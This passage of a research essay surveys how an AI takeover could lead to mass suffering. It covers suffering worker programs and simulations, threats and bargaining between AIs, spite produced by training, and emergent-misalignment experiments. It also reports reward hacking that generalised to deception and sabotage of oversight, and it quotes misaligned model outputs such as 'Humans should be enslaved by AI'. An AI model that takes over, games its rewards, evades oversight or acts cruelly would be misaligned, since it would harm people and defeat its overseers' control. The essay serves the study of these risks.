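Like Daniel and Baumann, Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might use something like pain to steer its workers, since pain evolved to steer animals' behavior. They add that such an AI may have no empathy to hold it back. People have empathy partly because their ancestors had to get along with each other, but an AI that had defeated all its rivals would have no such reason to develop it.

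They also borrow a theory from the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. In her theory, negative emotions push an animal towards a specific response, such as fleeing when it is afraid, while joy makes it play, which builds skills and friendships that may be useful later. An AI running a command economy might have use for the specific responses but little use for workers who build up resources of their own, so its workers could feel plenty of distress and almost no joy. The argument is ingenious, but it applies a theory of human emotion to machines that might have no emotions.

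For this to produce mass suffering, the workers must be able to suffer, and a painful design must use no more resources than a painless one. If the two use the same amount, an indifferent AI might choose either. Sotala and Gloor call the first condition "a major question mark". If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that ignores the question will probably run a great many of them. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, far fewer programs could suffer.

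There are good reasons to doubt the second condition. The philosopher David Pearce has argued for minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would avoid a mistake because it felt less wonderful than the alternative. A designer could also leave out feelings. Evolution could only modify existing animals in small steps, whereas an engineer can give a robot a sensor that detects damage and a program that selects a response. The evolution of pain shows that it works, but is weak evidence that it is the best design for a worker that can reason.

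History gives some support to the optimists. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, thinks people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for slaves by doing the work better, and meat grown from cells could reduce factory farming in the same way if it became cheaper. But the machines that replaced slaves didn't need minds, while an AI's workers might need something like them. West accepts that the search for efficiency could still lead to suffering.

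Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson both considered a workforce of uploaded human brains. Bostrom pointed out that nobody knows whether happy uploads would be the most productive, since anxious ones might work harder. Hanson expects them to be mostly happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. An AI that copied human brains to get workers quickly would also copy the capacity for pain, but it could instead design workers that lack it.

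Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that wants as much happiness as possible and accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives, or about $3 \times 10^{21}$ for a year's delay. It might send workers that suffer if they were ready before workers that don't. An AI indifferent to suffering but in the same hurry would have even less reason to wait, and Soares expects such an AI to burn the biosphere to start slightly earlier.

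Haste matters most for the first generation of workers, though. An AI that lasted for billions of years would have time to replace them before most of its work was done. So haste makes some suffering more likely, but the long-run total would depend mainly on whether the best design for a worker is one that suffers.

DiGiovanni compares these workers with slaves. He says slaveholders generally didn't set out to cause suffering, except through corporal punishment, but permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration. He thinks it is unclear how feasible it would be to design digital minds that suffer little. I found no published probability for this in his guide or in later work.

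A little compassion might be enough to prevent the suffering if doing so took few resources. Greenblatt expects many people to survive because AIs will probably care about them slightly, and such an AI might spare its workers from suffering too. But it might care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like human ones, which Sotala and Gloor list as one way a superintelligence could end up running vast numbers of suffering programs. People could then live in comfort under an AI whose workers suffered.

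### Simulations and experiments

DiGiovanni is more confident that AIs would want knowledge. He thinks it likely, on the face of it, that a spacefaring civilization with difficult goals would have strong incentives to understand the universe better. He also finds it plausible that it would run highly detailed simulations if it could. More detail gives better forecasts, but it also makes the simulated creatures more likely to have experiences. An AI seeking accurate forecasts would therefore be more likely to create creatures that can suffer.

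Sotala and Gloor describe a variant of DiGiovanni's simulated evolution, in which the AI could rerun the history of life on Earth many times and count how often intelligence appears, to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilizations.

One accurate rerun of Earth's history would cause only as much suffering as the original, which isn't enough for an s-risk by Daniel's threshold. But studying a rare event takes many runs. If intelligence evolved in only one history in a million (an invented figure), the AI would need several million runs to see it happen a few times, and would cause several million times as much suffering as there has been on Earth so far.

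However, a coarse model may be enough. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air. To estimate how often intelligence evolves, an AI might need population sizes, mutation rates and changes in the climate, but not what any particular mouse experiences. Detail also uses computing power, so an AI that simulated every brain could run fewer simulations. It could also start from the steps it was unsure about, skipping hundreds of millions of years.

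A defender of the argument can answer that evolution depends on how animals behave, which depends on their brains. If the only reliable way to predict an animal's choices is to run something very like its brain, the coarse model will give the wrong answer. Nobody knows how often this would be true. The objection that a coarse model is enough seems strongest for most of the animals in a simulated ecosystem, because averages would be enough for them. It is weaker where the AI wants to predict an individual mind, such as a rival's, but then the AI would need far fewer simulations.

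The AI could also experiment on minds directly. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that puts simulated humans in various situations to study their psychology, then destroys them. An AI would do this only if it wanted to know something that it couldn't work out using fewer resources, and didn't mind hurting the subjects.

Experiments put living people at more risk than the other by-products of an AI's work, because an AI that wanted to study intelligent animals would have people close at hand. But it would probably already know a great deal about people from their writing, and it wouldn't need billions of subjects to learn the rest. Keeping a few thousand captives in agony would be horrific, but nowhere near the scale of an s-risk. To reach that scale, the AI would have to run enormous numbers of copies of its subjects, which would be useful only as long as it kept learning something new from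 them.

Tomasik gave experiments and simulations four times as much weight as worker programs in his tally for a rogue AI. Neither DiGiovanni nor Sotala and Gloor say which is more likely.

### Threats that have to be carried out

A threat to cause suffering works only against someone who cares about suffering. To extort an AI that only wants paperclips, another AI would threaten to destroy paperclips. So a threat to torture people or digital minds requires at least two powerful agents, and the one being threatened must care about suffering. After a takeover, the threatened agent might be an AI still loyal to humans, a misaligned AI with a little compassion, or an alien civilization. If a single indifferent AI controls everything within reach, it has nobody to threaten. Greenblatt similarly questioned why anyone would care enough about a powerless group of humans for threats against them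 to work.

Compassion therefore gives an AI a reason to spare its workers, but it also gives the AI's rivals a reason to threaten them. Sotala and Gloor see the same problem in their own proposal to give an AI a simple backup goal in case its main one turns out to be unsafe. If the backup goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences could have an incentive to create large amounts of it to make the AI do what they wanted.

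The main argument against this route is that highly capable agents might be expected to foresee the harm from carrying out threats and settle beforehand. DiGiovanni notes that carrying out a threat leaves every party worse off, and he accepts that this gives AIs an incentive to avoid such an outcome.

Rational humans face the same incentive, and they still have wars. DiGiovanni thinks the well-studied causes of conflict between rational people would apply to superhuman AIs too, and cites the political scientist James Fearon, who explained in 1995 how rational states can end up fighting. Suppose two AIs want the same resources, worth 100 units in total, and a war would cost each of them 20. If they are equally strong, each can expect $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ from fighting. Any split that gives both more than 30 is better for both, so they have every reason to agree on one. Two things can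 prevent this:

- Private information. Suppose each AI has weapons the other doesn't know about, and each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each then expects 60 from fighting, and no split of 100 gives both of them 60. They could compare their strength honestly, but each gains by exaggerating, and showing a secret weapon to an enemy can make it useless.
- Inability to commit. Suppose the AIs are equally strong now, but one will have a 90% chance of winning next year. By then the weaker one would expect $0.1 \times 100 - 20 = -10$ from a war, and would have to accept whatever it was offered, even nothing. The stronger AI can promise to be generous, but if it can't bind itself, the weaker one does better to fight now and expect 30.

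AIs might be able to overcome both problems, for example by letting each other inspect their code or by building successors that have to keep a promise. But the ability to make binding promises can also cause wars. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because verifying what the other has done takes time, each locks in its demand before it learns of the other's, and together they irrevocably demand 120%. His earlier guide adds that AIs trained separately by different developers might have incompatible standards for a bargain, or might not be transparent enough to each other.

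A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. In one version, the two sides agree that if negotiations break down they will simulate the war and abide by the result, without fighting it. In another, an AI gives its successor a surrogate goal, something new that it cares about slightly more than what its rivals would otherwise threaten. An AI that cared about people could build a successor that minded the destruction of some harmless object even more. A rival would then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if the talks failed. (This is close to the decoy that Yudkowsky rejected because he expected the AI to undo it.)

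DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, agrees that AIs will probably use methods like these by default, but thinks this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". The agreement is significant because the Center has more reason than most to stress the danger of conflict. But "likely" could mean 70% or 95%, which leaves considerable room for things to go wrong.

He worries that people will rule the methods out by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, extinction would make mass suffering more likely, because nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal and the surviving AI would remain vulnerable to the worst threats.

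An AI might also refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. A post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications for 2026 describes three obstacles. Agents may make higher demands, presumably because a breakdown in bargaining would harm them less. They may also worry about what taking part would signal about their aggressiveness. And if several safe Pareto improvements are available, the agents have to agree on one, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

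*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how far such methods can reduce the damage. According to the 2026 agenda, an earlier version gave conditions under which every agent prefers the same method and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. An AI that cares about suffering would presumably rather give in than see a threat of mass torture carried out, so if real AIs met these conditions, such threats would never be carried out.

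The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently, and each must be able to verify what the other would have done in response to different commitments. Each must also believe that a rival who refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. DiGiovanni wants to relax these assumptions or understand them better, and he says that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it makes an unconditional offer that a rival could exploit. He also found that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't show how a superintelligence would reason.

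Conflict between AIs can also lead to suffering without a takeover. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AI systems trying to do what their overseers want could still get into conflicts those overseers wouldn't endorse. It also suggests that it may be possible to make conflict less likely even among unaligned AIs. An estimate of the suffering caused by all AI conflict would therefore include some that is unrelated to a takeover.

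### How much the answer changes an estimate

The chance that a takeover leads to mass suffering as a by-product is roughly three probabilities multiplied together. The first is that digital minds can suffer. The second, $w$, is that the AI's most efficient workers or simulations would suffer on a vast scale if they can suffer. The third is that nobody in charge cares enough to remove the suffering. The table uses invented values of 50% for the first and 90% for the third, and varies only $w$. It assumes that digital suffering is equally likely whether or not people survive.

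| $w$ | Mass suffering as a by-product, given takeover | Ratio of extinction to suffering if 25% of takeovers kill everyone | Same, if 95% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.45% | 56 to 1 | 211 to 1 |
| 30% | 13.5% | 1.9 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 90% | 40.5% | 0.6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

The 25% is Greenblatt's original estimate, and the 95% represents someone who, like Soares, expects almost no chance of survival. If digital work needs no suffering, this kind of suffering becomes very unlikely. If it does need suffering, even someone in the last column should expect about two in five of the takeovers that kill everyone to also fill space with suffering machines. A reader certain that digital minds can suffer would get 81% in the bottom row, so suffering would follow most takeovers.

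Very little of this depends on whether AIs are kind or cruel. Two people could agree that a typical rogue AI would be indifferent to everyone and still give estimates that differ ninetyfold, because they disagree about whether pain is a useful part of a mind or an accident of evolution.

Mass suffering caused by threats requires a longer chain of events. Suppose there is a 50% chance that several powerful agents remain after a takeover, a 40% chance that one of them cares about suffering, a 5% chance that their bargaining fails, and a 20% chance that the failure involves someone carrying out a threat of mass suffering. Multiplying these values, which are also invented, gives 0.2%. That is less than half the figure in the table's top row and about a two-hundredth of the figure in the bottom row.

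Even if suffering is more likely to arise as a by-product than from threats, threats could matter more. A threat works best if it is as horrible as possible, while a worker's pain needs to be only as bad as the job requires. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's idea that civilizations might arrange matter to produce the most pleasure, or the most suffering, per unit of energy, and they point out that someone might maximize suffering this way for extortion. If such a threat caused 1,000 times as much suffering as an economy of unhappy workers, a 0.2% chance of it would contribute about five times as much expected suffering as a 40.5% chance of the unhappy economy.

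This may be why researchers who agree about the mechanisms prioritize different ones. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, an undated plan for testing AI systems, Mia Taylor writes that the Center on Long-Term Risk is "primarily concerned" with the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AIs. She doesn't say that conflict is the most likely source of suffering, and the concern could instead reflect how bad the outcome would be.

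Gloor, writing for the same organisation in 2018, gave most attention to by-products. Tomasik did the same in his tally, which has no separate entry for threats. Baumann leaves open whether by-products or deliberate harm contributes more expected suffering, and says only that suffering in nature seems less worrying than either.

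## Could an AI come to want suffering?

An AI that has no wish to hurt anyone stops causing suffering once a painless method works better or its last rival is gone, but an AI that wants suffering for its own sake has no such reason to stop. DiGiovanni thinks few agents are likely to have that goal, but he takes seriously three ways an AI could acquire it: training could reward spite, the AI could copy vengefulness from human data, or developers could almost succeed in giving it good values.

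### Training that rewards harm

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the fullest account of how training could produce spite. It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This covers a general wish to harm, a desire for revenge and hatred of a particular group. A spiteful AI wouldn't necessarily want suffering, since it would frustrate an agent that only wanted paperclips by destroying paperclips. But people and animals badly want not to suffer, so hurting them is an obvious way to frustrate them.

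Training can favour spite when trainers select agents by rank. Suppose an agent can either earn 3 points, or earn 1 point and cost its rival 5 (invented numbers). An agent trained to raise its own score takes the 3 points. If the trainers keep whichever agent finishes further ahead, the second option is better, because it gives a lead of 6 instead of 3. Over millions of such games, harm to the rival becomes a reliable sign of success, and the agent may come to want that harm for its own sake.

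Spite can also be an advantage because of how others react. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver is known to enjoy crashes, the other will usually swerve. The Center cites theoretical work in which selection favours spiteful preferences in games like this, but also a result that the advantage disappears when nobody can observe the preferences. AIs that could inspect each other's code might therefore be better at keeping promises and also more likely to benefit from spite.

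The Center gives a third example, in which agents learn to punish any betrayal forever. If the threat works, no agent betrays another during training, so the punishment never happens and training does nothing to make it less harsh.

Human evolution offers a rough precedent. According to the Center, few people want to do others great harm whatever the circumstances, but the desire for revenge is found everywhere. In economic experiments, people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, even though it can't deter anything. Revenge probably evolved as a deterrent, and people now pursue it for its own sake.

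Spite would also make wars between AIs more likely. Take the earlier example of two equally strong AIs dividing 100 units, where a war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from fighting, so without spite each accepts any share above 30. Now suppose each AI also subtracts $k$ points for every unit its rival gets. It then accepts a share $x$ only if

$$x - k(100 - x) \geq 30 - 30k, \quad \text{so} \quad x \geq \frac{30 + 70k}{1 + k}.$$

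With $k = 0.5$, each demands at least 43.3, which leaves a narrow range of possible deals. With $k = 1$, only an equal split is acceptable to both. With $k = 2$, each demands at least 56.7, so no deal is possible. If only one is spiteful, a deal always exists, because the other still accepts 30.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A reader commenting on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* found the comparison with evolution relevant, but added that language model training had so far included no phase of competition between agents. Researchers have since tried such training, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning turned cooperative models into opportunistic ones that exploited even advanced commercial models. Those models were selfish, whereas a spiteful agent would accept a loss to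 hurt its partner.

The Center has tested for spite more directly by training models on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and checking whether they became spiteful in general. It had not published the results when it described the work in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). So the argument from selection rests on theory and a comparison with human evolution.

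### Traits copied from people

An AI that learns from people could also pick up their desire for retribution. DiGiovanni's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced vengeful messages in 2023. He notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A 2016 paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the punishment of "sinners" by religious fundamentalists as one example of the flawed values an AI might receive.

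On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have regarded the eternal torture of most of humanity as just. An AI that learned this doctrine accurately could create a hell without any error in its training. (If it did so because its developers wanted it to, this wouldn't count as an AI takeover.)

Another reader of the spite report suspected that an AI with spitefulness, psychopathy or sadism would tend to have the other two traits as well. The reader cited a psychological study of 1,261 people in which spitefulness had a correlation of 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with sadism, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

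Experiments on language models give this idea some support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, in a collaboration that included the Center, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw the user wasn't told about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI safety research highlights of 2025* (2025) gives examples that include praise for Nazis, the claim that "Humans should be enslaved by AI" and advice to solve marital problems by murder.

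Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on any set of wrong answers, but not when trained on correct ones. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

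Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The only feedback was a score that was higher for worse answers, and this was enough to produce misalignment on several topics. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so the researchers suggest that the training may draw on something already present in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" or the name AntiGPT.

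They then looked for that character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and, out of 2.1 million, found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

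*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found similar overlap in a different part of the model, the attention heads (components that pass information between words). Three separately fine-tuned models shared three of their five most important heads. Replacing the most important heads with the original model's versions greatly reduced the misaligned answers.

These results fit the idea that a model learns malicious characters from human text and that narrow training can bring one out, but they don't show that the character is sadistic. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted anything illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. That answer counts as misaligned, as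 would one expressing a wish to torture people. About ten of their 44 test questions concern health, and only three are about what is wrong with humans.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, in 8 models and with 13 training sets. Models with similar overall scores could have very different profiles. I found no figure for how often a model expresses a wish for others to suffer, which would be the relevant measure for the question of torment.

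### How easily the effect appears

Emergent misalignment would matter more if developers could cause it by accident. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, reports that training on examples of models gaming the scoring of harmless tasks sometimes caused emergent misalignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Anthropic also found broad misalignment in an experimental model that had learned to cheat in this way. But when Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

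A later paper, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more severely misaligned (correlation 0.67), which is a bad sign if future models are larger, though 12 models is a small sample. In most cases the models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance. For commercial models whose intermediate versions are unavailable, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

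According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), emergent misalignment is very sensitive to minor features of the training data and may partly reflect how researchers measure it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that it varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will become misaligned.

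Prevention can also wear off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains the internal features behind the effect. It worked well for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment came back when training continued.

### From cruel text to a cruel goal

A model can write cruel text without having a cruel goal that would last through a takeover. Such a goal would have to guide the AI's actions even when cruelty interfered with its other goals, and persist despite attempts to train it away.

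None of the traits in these experiments passes that test. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found that misalignment could be removed just as quickly, but that result depended largely on the length of the answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could switch models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A trait that a little more training can add or remove is hardly a stable goal. But these models had no opportunity to protect their traits, so the experiments can't show what a more capable AI would do.

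*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that language models' ordinary preferences are consistent and reliably predict the advice they give, but don't consistently affect how well they perform tasks. A model that talks about punishing people might therefore not work any harder for a chance to do it.

DiGiovanni argues that an AI with goals of its own has a strong incentive to keep them from changing. What matters, then, is which traits an AI has when it becomes able to protect them. The Center's spite report considers two possibilities:

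- Early habits may matter a great deal. The AI picks up rough motives during training, and at some point they harden into a coherent goal. A habit of harming rivals could then become part of that goal, and removing it early could make a lasting difference.
- Early habits may matter very little. The AI ends up with whatever goal best fits its training objective and the natural tendencies of its design. A spiteful goal would then come from an objective that rewards spite, such as finishing ahead of others.

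Soares has argued, in a wider debate about how AIs form goals, that it is very hard to predict how an AI's early traits will settle into a final goal. If he is right, we can infer little from a cruel model today about the AI that might take over. The Center thinks the debate is too undeveloped for strong conclusions.

A hopeful version of Soares's point is that an AI able to reflect on its values may discard crude leftovers from training. Greenblatt relied on something like this when he gave only a 4% chance that an AI's active motives lead it to kill everyone. The argument is reasonable if cruelty conflicts with the rest of what the AI values. But an agent reflects using the values it already has. Many thoughtful people have examined their belief in retribution and kept it, and an AI that valued revenge might do the same.

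The malicious personas Levin describes could do great harm even if they did not survive reflection. An AI that adopted one for a week could kill or torture the people within its reach. To cause suffering on a cosmic scale, it or its successors would have to stay cruel for as long as it took to spread through space.

### The danger of almost getting it right

The near miss differs from the other two routes because it becomes more likely as developers get better at giving an AI human values. An AI that wants paperclips pays attention to minds only when they are useful to it, but an AI that cares about minds may make creating them its main purpose. It would then repeat any mistake about what is good for them wherever it creates them.

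Tomasik's essay on near misses distinguishes two cases. In SignFlip, an AI with a perfect description of human values minimises them because of a reversed sign, which is Yudkowsky's cosmic ray example. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, and the AI fills space with minds that are slightly abnormal and suffer from something like severe mental illness. Tomasik considers the second case slightly more realistic, but he expects far less suffering per mind in it because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

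He compares the risk to the Laffer curve, which economists use to show that a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% or 100% and most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, developers would never come close enough for a near miss. With perfect research they wouldn't miss. A toy model makes the shape clear. Let $a$ be the chance that an AI ends up caring about minds, and suppose that, if it does, it also gets the details right with chance $a$. The chance of a near miss is then $a(1 - a)$:

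- 9% when $a$ is 10%
- 25% when $a$ is 50%
- 9% when $a$ is 90%

Better alignment raises the risk to the left of the peak and lowers it to the right of it. Nobody knows where the real peak is, and most of the near misses in this model needn't involve any suffering.

Tomasik gives no probability for a near miss, though his one-in-a-million figure could easily be mistaken for one. He supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering possible. Persuading an AI to care about suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a flipped sign would create all the suffering possible. The two balance if the chance of a flipped sign is one in a million, and above that, he says, teaching the AI to oppose suffering does more harm than good. The millionth is made up. If the default future contained a thousandth of the possible suffering, the break-even chance would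 be one in a thousand, so the less suffering people expect by default, the more reason they have to worry about a flipped sign.

He calls this calculation simplistic and has no firm view on whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that nearly shares human values might know enough to avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maker would have no qualms about simulating them. The near-miss AI might also have such a distorted idea of what a mind is that it creates few minds that can feel. But if anything like SignFlip is possible, he thinks it could be terrible enough to outweigh these considerations, even if it is very unlikely.

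### A reversed sign at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a style that people liked. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, and the company trained the model to produce text they would rate highly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so that training pushed the model towards text the raters would dislike.

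Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a training term that depends on how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, a result OpenAI described as "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

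The incident shows that a competent company can reverse a reward by accident, and that the system can still write fluently afterward. It also supports Yudkowsky's worry about describing what people hate, because the raters' instructions determined what the reversed model produced. However, GPT-2 was only generating text that scored badly. It had no power, no plan and no interest in anyone's suffering, and the researchers could stop using it.

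In an online discussion prompted by the bug, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, two commenters gave numbers. One considered an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of the intended objective, and put the chance that it kills everyone before anybody notices at under one in a million, mainly because such a system would probably fail to learn anything. The other first put the chance of a sign-flip catastrophe at around 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after reading this argument.

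The first figure assumes that the error has occurred and concerns death rather than torment, while the second covers the whole chain of events, including the error. If the chance of takeover is 22%, as Christiano estimates, 1 in 30,000 would mean about one takeover in 6,600, though this combines two people's guesses. The 1 in 30,000 figure is also over 30 times Tomasik's break-even chance. Neither number is firm enough to show that teaching an AI to oppose suffering is dangerous, though anyone who accepted both would have to conclude that it is.

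The first commenter's reasoning also doesn't fully match current practice. Developers usually apply rewards to a language model that has already learned a great deal, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, rather than to an AI that knows nothing. The commenter accepted that a sign error would be possible if developers inserted an explicit goal into an AI that was already very capable, but seriously doubted that they would build an AI that way.

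The strongest reassurance is that the mistake would be obvious early on, because an AI that suddenly does the opposite of what its developers want is easy to spot while it is weak. The commenters thought such an AI would need time to learn to deceive anyone, but others in the discussion worried about a very fast increase in capability, a rushed project, or an error introduced after training. Tomasik adds that independent teams could specify the goal separately and compare the results. These precautions work well against a reversed sign but less well against MisconfiguredMinds, where the AI's mistake about happiness might look like success.

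### How researchers weigh this route

Most researchers who compare the routes to mass suffering think an AI is less likely to want suffering than to cause it as a means or a by-product. DiGiovanni thinks most possible alignment failures would leave an AI indifferent to suffering, because suffering isn't important to most goals. He makes an exception for near misses, because suffering is already central to the decisions of an AI built to reduce it. Daniel thought evil intent accounted for only a tiny part of the risk, and Gloor expected most near misses to be no worse than an ordinary takeover.

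The Center on Long-Term Risk takes the route more seriously than these remarks might suggest. It calls the malicious characters it studies in language models "especially concerning from an s-risk perspective". The work also has practical appeal, because some measures against spite, such as not selecting agents by rank, may take little effort and may still work if alignment fails, which is when a takeover is most likely. The spite report expresses uncertainty about whether anyone could make a misaligned AI less spiteful, but concludes that the idea deserves some effort.

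I found no estimate that anyone had revised because of the experiments on emergent misalignment, and it isn't obvious how large a revision would be reasonable. Let $x$ be the chance that training leaves a cruel trait in the AI that takes over, and $y$ the chance that the trait survives in the AI's lasting goals. The table uses invented values for $x$ and $y$ and Greenblatt's original 25% for extinction.

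| $x$ | $y$ | AI wants suffering, given takeover | Extinction compared with this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 250 to 1 |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 25 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1,250 to 1 |

Someone impressed by the experiments might move from the first row to the second. Someone equally impressed who expects reflection to remove nearly all such traits would be in the third. The experiments are evidence about $x$, but researchers can hardly measure $y$ until an AI can protect its own goals.

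## Attempts to calculate or survey the probability

Almost every probability so far has been one person's guess. Researchers might improve on these guesses by using a model to break the question into parts that are easier to judge, or by surveying many informed people. They have tried both, but nearly always to answer a related question.

### Dickens's model of the far future

Michael Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, built a spreadsheet to decide where to donate. It compares charities that hand out cash, campaign for farm animals or work on AI safety. Their effects on the distant future turned out to matter most, so he assigned probabilities and values to the forms that future might take. These include hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible for the energy it uses, and dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce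 as much suffering as possible.

Dickens first gave hedonium 5% and dolorium 1%. He also gave 20% to a civilization that stays on Earth and 40% to one that fills the universe with biological life, which leaves 40% for futures run on machines. The chance of dolorium is 1% if his figure is a share of all futures, or 0.4% if it is a share of only the machine futures. In both cases dolorium is a fifth as likely as hedonium.

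Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, questioned that ratio in a comment on Dickens's model. He asked whether people would really be a fifth as likely to aim for the worst possible world as for the best, and what a poll would show if it offered them the choice. About an hour later, Dickens agreed that the figure was too high and cut the ratio from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50. If the probability of hedonium stays at 5%, the probability of dolorium falls from 1% to 0.1%. Shulman's argument was good, but such a large change without new evidence shows that the original estimate was not very firm.

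Dickens assigned some probability to dolorium because he saw a "non-astronomically-small chance" of a malevolent AI. Shulman asked whether he meant an AI with a reversed sign, or an indifferent one, such as a paperclip maker, that had some practical reason to create the worst possible world. Dickens thought the most likely causes were a reversed sign or an AI designed for something like conquering other nations, and he called both "pretty remote".

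The 0.1% covers only the most extreme value-driven outcome. It leaves out the suffering workers and simulations that Gloor and Tomasik worried about most, and it may include AIs that are doing roughly what a hostile government wanted. No published probability was found for a future under an indifferent AI. For futures that humans run, Dickens's first rough inputs did include suffering as a by-product. He gave a 10% chance that a civilization of computer minds would create suffering simulations, which would make up 1–10% of all its minds.

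Hedonium and dolorium dominate the value of the machine futures. Dickens valued the energy needed to run one human brain at 1,000 if it goes into hedonium and at 1 if it runs a human-like mind as well off as a wealthy person today. The table assumes that dolorium is as bad as hedonium is good and that every machine civilization uses the same amount of energy.

| Future | Probability | Value per unit of energy | Probability × value |
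| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonium | 5% | +1,000 | +50 |
| Human-like minds on computers | 30% | +1 | +0.3 |
| Dolorium, first figure | 1% | −1,000 | −10 |
| Dolorium, revised figure | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 |

With the first figure, the machine futures are bad on average for anyone who counts suffering more than about five times as heavily as happiness. With the revised figure, the threshold is about 50, so these futures would still be bad on average under Gloor's weight of roughly 100.

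The inputs affect Dickens's ranking of charities less than they affect the value of the future, because he didn't take the calculated values at face value. He started from a prior, which is a view of how much good charities do before looking at any particular one, and let each calculation move him away from it. Let $\sigma_p$ be the uncertainty of the prior and $\sigma_c$ the uncertainty of the calculation, both in powers of ten. For the kind of distribution he used, the calculation gets a weight of

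$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_c^2}.$$

Dickens used 0.5 for $\sigma_p$ in most of his tests. If $\sigma_c$ is 1 (a value made up for illustration), $w$ is 0.2, so multiplying the assumed value of the future by ten makes a charity look only $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6, times better. This reduces the effect of extreme inputs on a donor's estimate, but it doesn't make the inputs more accurate.

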